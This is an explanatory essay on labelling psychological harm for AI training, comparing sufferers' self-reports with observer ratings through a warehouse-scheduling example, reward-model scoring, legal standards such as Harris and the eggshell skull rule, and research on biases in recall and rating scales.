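# First-Person Reports and Third-Party Ratings as Training Signals for Psychological Harm

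## Two ways to label psychological harm for a learning system

Psychological harm is the mental part of an injury, loss or mistreatment, such as distress, fear, humiliation or loneliness. Developers who want an AI system to weigh such harm against other things have to give it examples, each with a harm label that records how bad the harm was. The label can come from the person harmed, who gives a first-person report (also called a self-report) of what they felt or how badly the episode affected them, or from someone else, who gives an observer rating of the same harm. The two sources often disagree, and a system trained on one may act differently from a system trained on the other.

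Suppose a system that plans warehouse shifts must choose between two remaining plans that produce the same output. Under the first, a worker lifts crates in a tight space and may sprain her wrist. Under the second, she joins a team whose members will not talk to her, and for some months she eats alone and hears about meetings afterwards.

That depends on who labelled the earlier cases. Strangers would probably have marked the isolation as minor. For *ManagerBench*, a test of how language models decide in management scenarios, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2025) asked 25 people to compare a harmful option with a safe one. A score of 1 meant that the harmful option was much more harmful, and 4 meant no difference. Scenarios with a risk of small injuries such as sprains and cuts averaged 2.12. Scenarios with a risk of loneliness or isolation averaged 3.75, the mildest of eight categories and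 close to no difference. Each of these two averages comes from only 16 judgements, with a wide spread. Simhi and colleagues kept only scenarios that people clearly saw as harmful for their main test, which excluded the isolation scenarios.

People who had been excluded might have chosen a different label. *Is Negative Attention Better Than No Attention?* describes three field studies of ostracism and harassment at work. Employees thought ostracism was less psychologically harmful than harassment. Yet when they described their own experience, ostracism was more strongly associated with low well-being and a weak sense of belonging, and in one large organisation only ostracism predicted who had left three years later. This makes it plausible that excluded workers would rate isolation well above "no difference". It does not settle the planner's choice, because the comparison was with harassment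 rather than a sprained wrist, and a correlation does not prove that exclusion drove anyone out. *Consequences of Workplace Ostracism*, a meta-analytic review, describes ostracism as a failure to engage with someone, which leaves a bystander little to observe.

### From a case to a decision

The planner's pipeline starts with a case: a description of something that happened or might happen to someone. A rater, who either lived through the case or read about it, attaches a label. A developer gathers many labelled cases and fits a model that predicts severity, meaning how bad a harm is on whatever scale the developer wants the model to learn (felt distress, lasting impairment and wrongfulness would be different scales). In the simplest version the model is a weighted sum:

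severity = w₁ × (physical injury) + w₂ × (months of exclusion) + w₃ × (humiliation) + …

Each w is a learned weight that sets how much a feature of the case raises the predicted severity. The planner then multiplies the severity of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the plan with the lower total.

Some invented numbers show how the planner's choice can depend on w₂. Suppose the first plan carries a 50% risk of a sprain with severity 30, and the second plan makes the exclusion certain. The first plan then has an expected harm of 15. With the rest of the system unchanged, the planner isolates the worker if outside raters' labels lead the model to give the exclusion a severity of 10, but risks the wrist sprain if excluded workers' own labels lead it to give a severity of 40.

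A planner of this kind is a value learner. It infers from human data how good or bad outcomes are, then uses those estimates to act or give advice. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a related version of the problem, in which the data are demonstrations of people's behaviour. It also represents what an agent cares about as a weighted sum of separate values.

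Harm labels usually reach chatbots less directly, through a reward model, which developers train on human judgements and then use to score another model's answers during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, describes the loop: the chatbot writes an answer, the reward model gives it a single score, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. If a manager asks such a chatbot about the excluded worker, old labels will have shaped its advice even though it was not trained on them directly.

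In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used people's judgments to set priorities in a kidney exchange, which matches patients who have a willing but incompatible donor with other such pairs. They showed 289 people from an online crowdsourcing marketplace all 28 pairings of eight fictional patients, who differed in age, drinking and history of skin cancer, and asked each time who should get the kidney. From the 8,092 choices, they estimated a score for each patient profile. The young, healthy, light drinker got 1, the same patient with skin cancer in remission got 0.24, and the old, heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission got 0.003. The matching algorithm used the scores only to break ties between solutions with equally many transplants. In simulations, it still matched patients with the top profile nearly twice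 as often as those with the bottom one, while the standard algorithm matched every profile about 62% of the time. Freedman and colleagues called this a proof of concept and said a real exchange should involve patients, donors and hospital staff.

### Ratings and comparisons

Harm labels mostly come in two formats. One is a numerical rating, which places a single case on a scale. For *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 participants each rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts to an AI system from 0 to 100, and they disagreed more about moderately to highly harmful prompts than about mildly harmful ones. One problem with such ratings is that people may use the scale differently, so one person's 60 may mean the same as another's 40. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI risk, also questions whether the distances between harms are meaningful. Annotators may agree that bodily harm is worse than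 a financial loss and that a financial loss is worse than a minor inconvenience, yet disagree about how far apart the three are, and the distance between psychological, financial and physical harm may have no meaningful size. The framework therefore uses only the order of harms by default.

A pairwise comparison asks for nothing but order. The rater sees two cases and says which is worse. To turn many such answers into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each case a a score s_a and assumes that

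P(a judged worse than b) = 1/(1 + exp(−(s_a − s_b)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as the gap grows. If 73 of 100 outside raters call the sprained wrist worse than the months of exclusion, the gap is ln(73/27), or about 1, since 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73. If 73 of 100 formerly excluded workers call the exclusion worse, the gap is about −1 and the exclusion has the higher score.

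Absolute scores and rankings are easy to combine. Reviewers in OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) scored each chatbot answer from 0 to 3 for safety and also ranked the answers for helpfulness. Developers can also convert one format into the other. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the most common practice is to reduce ratings to a chosen and a rejected answer and discard the size of the difference. Llama 2's developers kept the size, counting a 5 against a 2 as a margin of 3, but the Llama 3 team dropped it when the benefit shrank.

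Only the differences between Bradley–Terry scores affect the probabilities, which matters a good deal for the planner. Adding 5 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) has to fix the scores by making them sum to zero. The comparisons don't show whether either harm is bad in itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility.

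The other feature is that a wide gap between scores means that raters agree, and they can agree about a small difference. Nearly everyone would say that six months of exclusion is worse than five, so the model would put a large distance between two harms that are one month apart. Freedman and colleagues saw this in their own scores. Their top profile scored more than four times as high as the next, and they cautioned that saving the first patient need not be four times as important. The size of the gap hardly mattered for their matches because the algorithm used the scores only to break ties. When they replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, the matches barely changed. The size of the gap matters a lot for the warehouse planner, which multiplies severity by probability.

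### What the person harmed can report

People use "first-person" for at least three kinds of statement, and the excluded worker could make all of them. She can report a feeling, such as loneliness on most days last week, which she might rate 7 out of 10. She can judge her own harm, for example by saying that the past months have done her serious damage. Or she can name a trade-off she would accept, such as a sprained wrist in exchange for an end to the exclusion.

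A person can feel dreadful for a month and sincerely judge that it did them no harm. People also seem to judge harm to themselves by a different standard from harm to others. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), annotators rated AI-generated images separately for harm to themselves and harm to others, and 79% of them gave higher average scores for harm to others, while 11% did the reverse. The majority may have played down the effect on themselves or overestimated other people's fragility, and the gap alone doesn't show which.

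Trade-offs have a longer history in health economics, where researchers use them to set disability weights, numbers from 0 (full health) to 1 (death) for the severity of a condition. *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting* lists the main methods. In a time trade-off, if someone finds nine healthy years as good as ten years with the condition, the condition gets a weight of 0.1. In a standard gamble, people say what risk of death they would run for an improvement in health. In a person trade-off, they weigh benefits to different groups of people, so even a patient's answer is no longer only about her own life. Unlike a feeling score, a trade-off can put psychological and physical harm on a common scale, but the sufferer has to imagine a state that she may never have been in.

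### Who the observers are

Observers differ in what they can see. A lay rater, whether a crowd worker or a member of the public, normally has only a few sentences of text. A relative has known the person for years and may notice that they have stopped sleeping, but is rarely neutral. A clinician has training and usually a fixed classification. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians sorted bad medical advice into five World Health Organization classes, from no harm to death. The "severe" class requires major medical intervention, shortened life or lasting loss of function, so months of misery at work would probably not qualify.

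Language models now also rate harm. *MME-Safety* (2026), a safety benchmark, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to score severity from 0 to 10, with 1–3 for minor, reversible harm, 4–6 for irreversible harm short of death and 7–10 for lethal or catastrophic harm. The scale has no clear place for a harm that is terrible for a year and then passes. Ratings therefore depend in large part on the instructions given to the rater.

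The choice of observer can also change an official severity scale. The Global Burden of Disease study, which compares the health lost to different conditions worldwide, first took its disability weights from ten health experts who valued 483 health states. After criticism, it turned to more than 60,000 members of the public, as *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* recounts. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* notes that studies which asked both experts and the public got significantly different weights from the two groups. It favors asking the public on democratic grounds, because the weights guide the use of shared resources. That is a reason to count the public's views, but it doesn't establish who knows best what a condition is like.

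### Error, bias and validity

Labels can be wrong because of random error or bias. Random error makes ratings vary for no relevant reason, as when the same rater gives a 6 today and a 4 tomorrow. Bias shifts ratings in one direction. The clinicians' study above kept the more severe label whenever two raters disagreed, which biases its labels toward greater severity however careful the clinicians were.

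Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured the first kind of miss by giving the same people the same kidney-allocation choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. People departed from their usual answer about 10–18% of the time on controversial choices, and almost never on easy ones in the second of the two studies.

Reliability is the share of variation in a set of ratings that is not random error. If real differences between cases and random error contribute equally to one rater's scores, reliability is 0.5. Averaging the scores of four independent raters cuts the error variance to a quarter, which raises reliability to 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. Averaging does not reduce bias that the raters share, so ratings can be highly reliable even if every rater overlooks exclusion.

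A label is valid if it measures what it should. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked the emotions they believed each of their posts expressed. Other people and five language models then labelled the same posts. Agreement with the writers ranged from 0 to 0.45 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language models agreed with one another more than the human annotators did and came somewhat closer to the writers' labels, but despite this consistency they were still often wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* similarly describes AI feedback in general as low in noise and high in bias.

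### Why most labels come from outside

Li and colleagues observe that datasets for inferring an author's private states typically rely on third parties. Cost is one reason. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* estimates that a single human preference costs from $1 to more than $10, and one from a language model less than a cent.

Among human raters, though, price may not be the main obstacle. Li and colleagues paid authors $2.50 for a session and outside annotators $2.00, a difference of only 50 cents. Authors are harder to recruit because each post has only one, and the study struggled to find enough of them in some demographic groups. Privacy concerns reduce the supply further, since a worker who reports being excluded has to describe her colleagues to a stranger, and her employer may be paying for the data.

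Many training cases also have no real sufferer. Language models wrote the *ManagerBench* scenarios, so there is no isolated worker to ask. A developer could ask people who have been through something similar, but those people would be rating someone else's case.

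## What harm severity is supposed to measure

Waddah Mustapha saw dead flies in an unopened bottle of drinking water from his supplier. He became obsessed with what the water could have done to his family, and developed a major depressive disorder with a phobia and anxiety. A trial judge awarded him $341,775. An appeal court overturned the award, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld that decision in *Mustapha v. Culligan of Canada Ltd* (2008), although it accepted that his illness was a real injury and that the supplier's mistake had in fact caused it.

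How severe Mustapha's harm should be rated depends on what the label is meant to record. If it records how bad he felt, the rating should be high, and probably also if it records what the illness did to his life. If it records the harm for which the supplier was legally responsible, the Court put that at zero. A developer needs to choose among these before asking whether Mustapha or the judges labelled the case more accurately.

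The Happier Lives Institute's *The measurement of wellbeing* (2019), a guide to measuring how people's lives go, uses two oddly shaped jars to distinguish facts from value judgements. Which jar holds more water is a question of fact, even if people have to guess, but calling the fuller jar better is a value judgement. Deciding what "severity" means is also a value judgement, so the developer can't settle it with data about raters. Once the developer has chosen a definition, whether first-person reports or third-party ratings measure it more accurately is a question of fact.

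### Three targets

Felt distress is how bad an experience feels to the person who has it, over the time it lasts. The excluded worker from the warehouse knows this better than anyone else, because she has the feeling and other people must infer it. She knows it best while she is feeling it. The Happier Lives Institute considers prompting people to record their feelings one or more times a day the gold standard in measuring happiness. A worker who looks back over six months also has to rely on her memory, and people make measurable errors when they report their own distress.

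Lasting impairment is what the harm leaves a person unable to do, or able to do only with difficulty, such as sleeping, concentrating or trusting a new team. The worker and the people around her each see part of it. Her sister may notice that she has stopped seeing friends, her employer's records show the days she missed, and a clinician can compare her with many other patients. But observers miss some impairment. In the U.S. Supreme Court's sexual harassment ruling *Harris v. Forklift Systems, Inc.* (1993), Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that a victim need not prove that her productivity fell, only that a reasonable person in her place would also have found the job harder to do. A worker who keeps up her output by trying twice as hard looks well in the records, so a developer would want her account of the effort alongside the observers' account of the results.

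Whether someone is responsible for a harm depends on facts outside the sufferer's mind: what another person did, whether it caused the distress, and what that person could have foreseen. Grief after a natural death may feel the same as grief after a killing, even though only the killing has a culprit. The worker is an important witness to what her colleagues did, but she has no special insight into what they knew or intended, and she has a stake in the verdict. Someone who has heard both sides can usually judge responsibility better.

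Felt distress may not be enough to measure the severity of harm. Conversable Economist's *Robert Nozick utility monsters and experience machines* (2019) reprints passages from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) in which the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank. He argued that we would refuse to plug in for life because we want to do things and to be a certain sort of person, and the machine supplies only the feeling of it. If he is right, people can be harmed without feeling it. For example, a worker whose colleagues mock her behind her back has no distress to report if she never finds out. The argument depends on the intuition that people would refuse, and Conversable Economist is less confident of that than Nozick was.

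### The sufferer's authority

Philosophers use the term first-person authority for the presumption that a sincere speaker is right about her own present state of mind. If she says she is miserable, we don't normally ask for evidence. Adam Smith explained why from the observer's side in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He argued that our senses never carry us beyond our own person, so even when our brother is on the rack, we can only imagine what we would feel in his place. On this account, an outside rating of the excluded worker partly reflects the rater's own preferences, since someone who likes eating alone will imagine liking it.

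This argument allows that sufferers can be wrong about what they feel. It rests on outsiders having no independent way to check them. The Happier Lives Institute concedes that there is no objective way to show that a measure of feeling works. Researchers instead look at whether self-reports agree with other signs, such as smiling or friends' ratings. But smiling counts as a sign of happiness only because people who smile generally say they feel happy. Such signs can cast doubt on a single report, but it is hard to see how they could show that people are generally wrong about what they feel.

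There is also a historical argument, since observers have dismissed other people's suffering in the past. Smith noticed that when people hear someone lament and can't imagine being so upset themselves, they call it weakness. He did something similar when he wrote that a sick infant's uneasiness "can never be great" because the infant feels only the present moment and has no fear of the future. Courts have dismissed whole classes of suffering. *The Thin Skull Plaintiff Concept* (Bahr and Graham, 1982) describes an English decision, overruled in 1901, that fright without a physical impact was no injury in law. According to *Harris v. Forklift Systems, Inc* (McCaslin, 1993), the US Supreme Court first recognised a claim of sexual harassment in 1986, under a civil rights statute that dated from 1964.

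If most of the people who rate a kind of suffering have never experienced it, they may share a bias, and a model trained on their ratings would repeat that bias in every decision. This is a strong reason to collect labels from the people harmed, but it doesn't justify letting them decide who is to blame.

### The impartial judge

Smith also supplied the opposing ideal, writing that to judge our own conduct and feelings we have to view them as a "fair and impartial spectator" would. He imagined this spectator as a judge who knows the facts and has no stake in the matter. Smith's conscientious man sees himself as other people would see him "if they were better informed". A crowd worker who has read three sentences about the warehouse has no stake in the matter but knows little about it.

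A judge of this kind could compare severity across people. The excluded worker has felt only her own loneliness, so she can't tell whether her 7 is worse than a colleague's 7. The judge has felt neither person's loneliness but can at least apply one standard to both cases. That standard also stays the same when a sufferer's own standard shifts because she has become used to bad treatment.

Smith says that a spectator can find grief too strong to go along with or, more rarely, too weak. The spectator therefore judges whether a feeling is in proportion to its cause. That judgment is useful to a developer who wants to know whether the worker's colleagues behaved badly, but it doesn't measure how distressed the worker feels, because people still feel distress that is out of proportion to its cause.

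### Someone who has adapted to abuse

Suppose a woman's partner has insulted her and controlled her money for ten years, yet she rates the harm from the relationship at 2 out of 10. Cases like this are central to the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's criticism of judging how well people are doing by what they feel or want. People who live for a long time in deprivation, or under someone else's control, often lower their hopes to match their circumstances. Philosophers call the resulting preferences adaptive preferences. The mistreatment itself may have caused the woman's contentment.

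The problem with her label depends on why she gave a 2. She may feel little distress by now. In that case the label is about right for felt distress, but it leaves out the friends she has lost, the decisions she no longer makes, and her partner's conduct, which is just as severe even though she is used to it. Alternatively, she may feel as bad as ever but have shifted her scale, so that she now gives a 2 to what she once would have rated a 6. Or she may feel dreadful but not count it as harm because she thinks all relationships are like this, in which case she would report the distress only if asked how she feels.

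Research on disability helps a little in telling real adaptation from a change in how people use the rating scale. People's life satisfaction drops when they become disabled and then partly recovers. The Happier Lives Institute argues that if only their use of the scale had changed, they would appear to adapt to everything. But people adapt to some life events and not to others, and they adapt less to severe disability than to mild or moderate disability. This is decent evidence against a general drift in how people use scales, but weaker evidence about abuse, where the drift could be specific to the situation because an abuser may spend years telling the victim that nothing is wrong.

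An outside judge can notice a harm of this kind but may also see one where none exists. Smith describes a man who has lost his reason and who laughs and sings, while onlookers pity him more than anyone because they imagine being in his state with their own reason intact. Smith observes that we also pity the dead for lying in a cold grave, which does not trouble them, because we imagine ourselves in their place. An outside label for the abused woman therefore deserves more weight when it rests on something besides imagined feelings, such as what she can no longer do.

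Suppose new victims of some mistreatment rate its harm at 60 out of 100, while people who have adapted to it by their tenth year rate it at 20. A value learner that takes these reports at face value will learn that it is less harmful to mistreat people who already endure it than to mistreat someone new.

### Someone of extreme sensitivity

Nozick's utility monster is a being that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. A theory that maximises total utility seems to require everyone to sacrifice themselves to it. The counterpart for harm is a person who suffers far more than others from the same treatment. Suppose one warehouse worker reports a severity of 90 for a month of working alone, and each of ten colleagues reports 8. A planner that minimises total severity would isolate all ten colleagues, for a total of 80, rather than isolate her.

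Nozick found such implications unacceptable, but they don't show that her report is wrong. If she does suffer that much, 90 is the correct label for felt distress, and the problem is the rule that adds up the labels. The Happier Lives Institute treats how to aggregate as a moral judgement, separate from measurement. A developer who lowers her label to 20 for her colleagues' sake hides a fairness rule in a measurement, where other people are unlikely to look for it. If there should be a limit on how much of a burden one person's suffering can place on others, it belongs in the planner.

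The 90 may also reflect how the person uses the scale. The Happier Lives Institute calls people who feel what everyone else feels but report a higher number "language monsters", and the planner would favour them just as much. The institute doesn't expect either type to matter much in practice, because humans share a biology and correct one another's use of words (for example, a friend will tell you that a stubbed toe doesn't make a day terrible). It also cites a study of immigrants to Canada from over 100 countries, whose life satisfaction was similar to that of Canadians wherever they came from. Any remaining differences should cancel out in a large sample if they are random.

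That seems reasonable for a model trained on thousands of workers, where one extreme reporter barely changes the weights. It seems much less reasonable for a planner that asks the eleven people in one warehouse and acts on their answers, because one extreme reporter could change what it does.

An impartial judge would not let this worker dominate the plan, but might badly underestimate the harm to her. Raters of ordinary sensitivity would give her month about an 8, and if her 90 is genuine, they would miss nearly all of that harm.

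### Two legal rules as labelling rules

Courts have long had to combine the victim's view with an outsider's, and some of their rules can be used fairly directly to label a case.

Teresa Harris was a manager at Forklift Systems from 1985 to 1987. The company's president often insulted her in front of other employees for being a woman, and he made sexual remarks. When she complained, he claimed he had been joking and promised to stop, but he started again within weeks. She quit and sued. The trial court called it a close case but ruled against her, finding that the conduct was not severe enough to be expected to seriously affect her psychological well-being.

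The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that judgment and sent the case back. It held that a workplace is abusive when the victim perceives it as abusive and a reasonable person would too. The victim doesn't have to show psychological injury for the employer to be held responsible, because the law applies "before the harassing conduct leads to a nervous breakdown".

As a labelling rule, *Harris* counts a case as abusive only if both sources agree. A developer who needed scores could take the lower of the two, so that a worker's 40 and an outsider's 10 would give 10. This excludes complaints that only an unusually sensitive person would make, but if either source underrates a harm, the label does too.

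Justice Antonin Scalia joined the ruling but thought "abusive" was a vague standard and that adding "objectively" or a "reasonable person" did not make it clearer. The Court had listed factors to consider, including how often the conduct occurred and whether it was humiliating, but had not said how much of each was necessary. Scalia called specifying those amounts an impossible task. Anyone building a severity model still has to attempt it, because the model needs a weight for every feature.

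Under the eggshell skull rule, a wrongdoer must pay for the injury the victim actually suffers, even if a sturdier person would have escaped it. The best-known statement of the rule comes from *Dulieu v. White*, a 1901 English decision. A driver lost control of his horse and hit a tavern where a pregnant woman was working behind the bar. Nothing touched her, but she said the shock had made her give birth prematurely. The court held that the victim's unusually thin skull or weak heart is no defense to a claim for damages.

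Bahr and Graham found the same reasoning in older American cases. In 1892, Minnesota judges imagined a wrecked railway car from which every passenger escapes except one who is sick or lame. If the law compensated him only for what a healthy passenger would have suffered, he would get nothing. Every US jurisdiction now follows the rule, according to a legal reference work quoted in Advocate Magazine's *Presenting the “unusually susceptible” plaintiff to a jury*. The rule can also cover mental vulnerability. Stanford Law School's *The Daily Digest* (2011) describes a man who showed that his brain injury had made a debt collector's tactics more damaging.

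A developer who followed the eggshell rule would label the harm this person suffered, without reducing it because others would have felt less. The developer could not simply copy her report, because courts require proof of both the injury and its cause. Bahr and Graham distinguish a thin skull from an injury that the plaintiff already had or would have developed anyway. If the excluded worker's distress was 30 before the exclusion and 70 during it, and would otherwise have stayed at 30, the label for the exclusion should be 40, rather than the full 70 that a plain distress rating would attribute to her colleagues.

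In Mustapha's case, the Supreme Court of Canada limited the eggshell rule, under which a defendant must take a claimant as he finds him. The rule applies only if the claimant first shows that a person of ordinary fortitude would foreseeably have suffered a mental injury. Mondaq's *Supreme Court of Canada denies recovery in fly in the bottle case* explains that the trial judge erred by applying a subjective standard of vulnerability. York University's commentary, *Mustapha v. Culligan of Canada Ltd* (2008), suggests that trial judges will struggle to reconcile the ordinary-fortitude requirement with the Court's statement that the law treats mental and physical injuries alike.

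The table applies both rules to invented scores out of 100. It uses the person's own report as the measure of actual injury and sets the Canadian threshold at an outside rating of 30.

| Case | Own report | Outside rating | *Harris*: the lower score | *Mustapha*: own report if the outside rating is at least 30, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abused partner who has adapted | 20 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
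| Very sensitive person, trivial event | 90 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Very sensitive person, serious mistreatment | 90 | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| Excluded worker | 40 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Neither rule helps the abused partner unless someone finds evidence of injury beyond her own report. Outsiders rated the excluded worker's harm at 10, and nothing she could report would raise that label. Courts can defend that result because they are deciding whether to make somebody pay, and it seems unfair to charge people for injuries they could not foresee. The warehouse planner, by contrast, is choosing who will be hurt and can ask the worker beforehand how much working alone would hurt her.

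## How accurately people report their own distress

If the planner asks the warehouse worker how lonely she is, she might answer 7 out of 10. Some workers would deliberately give a number that is too high or too low. But even a worker who wants to be accurate has to notice the feeling, identify it, remember how she felt over the past few weeks and pick a point on a scale. She can make a mistake at any of these steps.

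### Noticing and naming

People don't monitor their moods all day. A worker busy with crates may notice only that she is tired and short-tempered, then realise when a friend asks that evening that she has been miserable since lunch.

To report distress accurately, a person has to be able to name what she feels. Psychologists use the term alexithymia for a marked difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings, and Finnish population surveys have found it in roughly one adult in ten. Someone with alexithymia may complain of a tight chest and bad sleep but sincerely deny being anxious. People who score high on alexithymia also tend to report more depression, so it is hard to say whether their reports will overstate or understate their distress. The measurement is also a little circular, because the standard questionnaire asks people to rate how well they know their own feelings.

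Developers can avoid some of this by asking about things people can describe without emotional vocabulary, such as sleep, appetite and how often they have cried.

### Remembering

Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments*, asked people to rate their pain every minute during a colonoscopy and to judge the total pain afterwards. The later judgements closely followed the pain at the worst moment and in the last three minutes. The procedures lasted from 4 to 67 minutes, but patients did not remember the long ones as especially bad. Psychologists call the first pattern the peak–end rule and the second duration neglect.

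The simplest version of the peak-end rule predicts that people remember an experience as the average of its worst moment and its last. Suppose one worker rates her loneliness 5 every week for 26 weeks, while another is excluded for only four weeks and gives ratings of 6, 9, 7 and 8. The rule predicts that the first will remember a 5 and the second an 8.5, although the weekly ratings add up to 130 for the first and 30 for the second. If labels followed this rule, a model trained on them would have little evidence that the duration of exclusion matters. It is uncertain how far the rule applies to this kind of distress, because a colonoscopy patient may not know how long the procedure took, but a worker who knows she has eaten alone since March can take that into account in her rating.

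The Happier Lives Institute prefers to prompt people for their feelings as they go about the day. People tend to remember feelings as stronger than they reported them in the moment. For *What to Do on Spring Break?* (2003), Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues had students record their feelings repeatedly during a holiday and recall them later. The students remembered both more pleasant and more unpleasant feeling than they had reported at the time. Broderick, Schwartz and colleagues (2008), in *The accuracy of pain and fatigue items across different reporting periods*, found the same upward shift in 83 rheumatology patients who had filled in an electronic diary about five times a day for a month. Their recall of a single day nevertheless corresponded well to that day's diary entries.

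Momentary reports are therefore the better label for felt distress, and a question about today is better than one about the last six months. Memories are still worth collecting to predict what people will choose to do. In the spring break study, students' memories of the holiday predicted whether they wanted to repeat it, and the feelings they had reported during it did not add to that prediction. An employer who wants to know whether a worker will quit should probably ask what she remembers of the job.

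### Asking more than once

Frequent prompts introduce another error, because people tend to report more distress the first time they are asked than they do later. A falling score could also mean that they feel better. To separate the two explanations, Shrout, Stadler and colleagues (2018), in *Initial elevation bias in subjective reports*, randomly assigned people to start at different times, so that on a given date some were answering for the first time and others had answered before. The first-time participants reported more, especially of negative states, and because the start times were random, real recovery could not explain the difference.

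A planner that surveyed isolated workers every month could easily mistake this drop in reported distress for workers adapting to isolation within a few weeks. To check, it would need a comparison group that starts the survey later.

Researchers usually check a questionnaire's consistency by giving it to the same people twice, close enough together that their condition should not have changed much. The correlation between the two sets of scores is the test–retest reliability.

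On the PHQ-9, people rate how often nine symptoms of depression have bothered them over the past two weeks, for a total from 0 to 27. *The PHQ-9* (Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, 2001) compared the form patients filled in at a clinic with their answers by telephone within 48 hours, and reported a correlation of 0.84 and average totals of 5.08 and 5.03. The PCL-5 covers 20 symptoms of post-traumatic stress, for a total from 0 to 80. *The Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Checklist for DSM-5* (Blevins, Weathers and colleagues, 2015) reported a test–retest correlation of 0.82 among students who had been through a trauma.

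Answers to broad questions about life are less reliable. Krueger and Schkade (2008), in *The reliability of subjective well-being measures*, interviewed 229 women twice, two weeks apart. The women's answers to a standard life satisfaction question correlated at 0.59 between interviews. A diary-based measure, which subtracted negative from positive feelings and weighted them by how long they lasted, correlated at 0.64. Some of the gap between these figures and a perfect correlation must reflect real change, particularly for the diary measure, since the two diaries described different days.

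A reliability of 0.84 sounds high, and for comparing groups it is. For one person it leaves a good deal of room. The typical size of the random error in a score is

SD × √(1 − reliability)

where SD is the standard deviation, the usual spread of scores in the group. If the SD is 6 points, the error is 6 × √0.16, or 2.4 points. The difference between two scores contains two such errors, so someone whose depression has not changed at all could easily move by 5 points, and about one time in twenty by nearly 7. A single worker's change from 12 to 8 is weak evidence that a new shift plan helped her. The same average change in 200 workers would be strong evidence that they now report less, though not that the plan was the cause.

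Test–retest figures also don't reveal whether someone habitually rates their distress higher or lower than others would, because a worker who always writes 7 where her colleagues would write 5 is perfectly consistent.

### Whether one person's 7 is another's 5

Such differences in scale use cancel out in a large sample if they are random, but not if one group uses the scale differently from another. If young workers use the top of the scale freely and older ones avoid it, a model will learn that the same exclusion is worse for young workers.

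Anchoring vignettes are one way to try to correct self-reports. Each person rates their own state and, on the same scale, the states of a few fictional people in short descriptions. Everybody reads the same descriptions, so differences in those ratings should show how each person uses the numbers.

An invented example has two workers, Mia and Tom, and three vignettes. The mild vignette describes someone who eats alone once a week and shrugs it off. The moderate one describes a man who eats alone most days and dreads Mondays. The severe one describes a woman whose colleagues haven't spoken to her for months and who has stopped sleeping.

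| | Own loneliness | Mild vignette | Moderate vignette | Severe vignette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 7 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Tom | 5 | 1 | 3 | 8 |

Mia is lonelier than Tom on the raw numbers, but she places herself between the mild and moderate cases, while Tom places himself between the moderate and severe ones. Tom is therefore lonelier after the correction. The correction only ranks people, unless the developer adds a statistical model that estimates each person's cut-offs.

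King, Murray and colleagues (2004) introduced the method in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. In one of their examples, respondents in China rated their say in government higher than respondents in Mexico did, although Mexico had competitive elections. When the researchers ranked each person's answer against that person's own vignette ratings, the order of the two countries reversed.

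The method relies on two assumptions that may not hold for psychological harm. The first is that people apply the same standard to themselves as to the fictional characters. Yet most of the annotators in *Just a strange pic*, the image-rating study described earlier, rated harm to others higher than harm to themselves. If Tom thinks other people are more fragile than he is, his vignette ratings will be too high relative to his self-ratings, and the correction will make him look better off than he is. The second assumption is that everyone pictures the same situation when they read a vignette. Someone who likes eating alone will probably picture the man who dreads Monday differently from someone who has been excluded by their team.

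Vignettes may still help with the woman from the previous section who rated ten years of abuse at 2 out of 10. Suppose she reads about a stranger in a relationship like hers. If she gives the stranger a 2 too, she may have shifted her scale or come to see such treatment as normal. If she gives the stranger an 8, a general shift in her scale is less likely to explain her own 2, and it makes sense to ask her about her feelings day by day.

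### Remembering whether it happened

Many harm labels depend on people's memory of whether the mistreatment happened at all. Childhood maltreatment is the best-studied case because several long-running studies recorded it at the time and asked the same people about it years later.

In *Agreement Between Prospective and Retrospective Measures of Childhood Maltreatment*, Baldwin, Reuben and colleagues (2019) combined 16 studies that had both kinds of measure, with 25,471 participants in total. Prospective measures were made during the participants' childhood, mostly from official records or interviews with parents, and retrospective measures were what participants reported later. On average, 52% of people with a prospective observation of maltreatment did not report any when asked, and 56% of those who did report it had no matching observation. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.19, on a scale where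 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Agreement depended heavily on the kind of event. In one study, kappa was 0.83 for the loss of a parent. Across studies, it was 0.09 for both emotional abuse and neglect, and only 15% of the people who recalled emotional abuse had a matching observation from the time. So the two sources disagree most about mistreatment that has no single event to record, which includes a lot of psychological harm.

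This disagreement can't all be put down to bad memory. Baldwin and colleagues point out that records may catch only the most severe cases, and that people may remember real abuse that no official ever saw. Agreement was also no worse among people who were older when asked, though steady forgetting would be expected to make it worse. But memory does have known faults. People may fail to report abuse because it did not distress them at the time, because somebody told them it wasn't abuse, or because therapy has since removed the distress from the memory. Suggestible people may come to remember things that did not happen, and depression can bias recall toward the negative.
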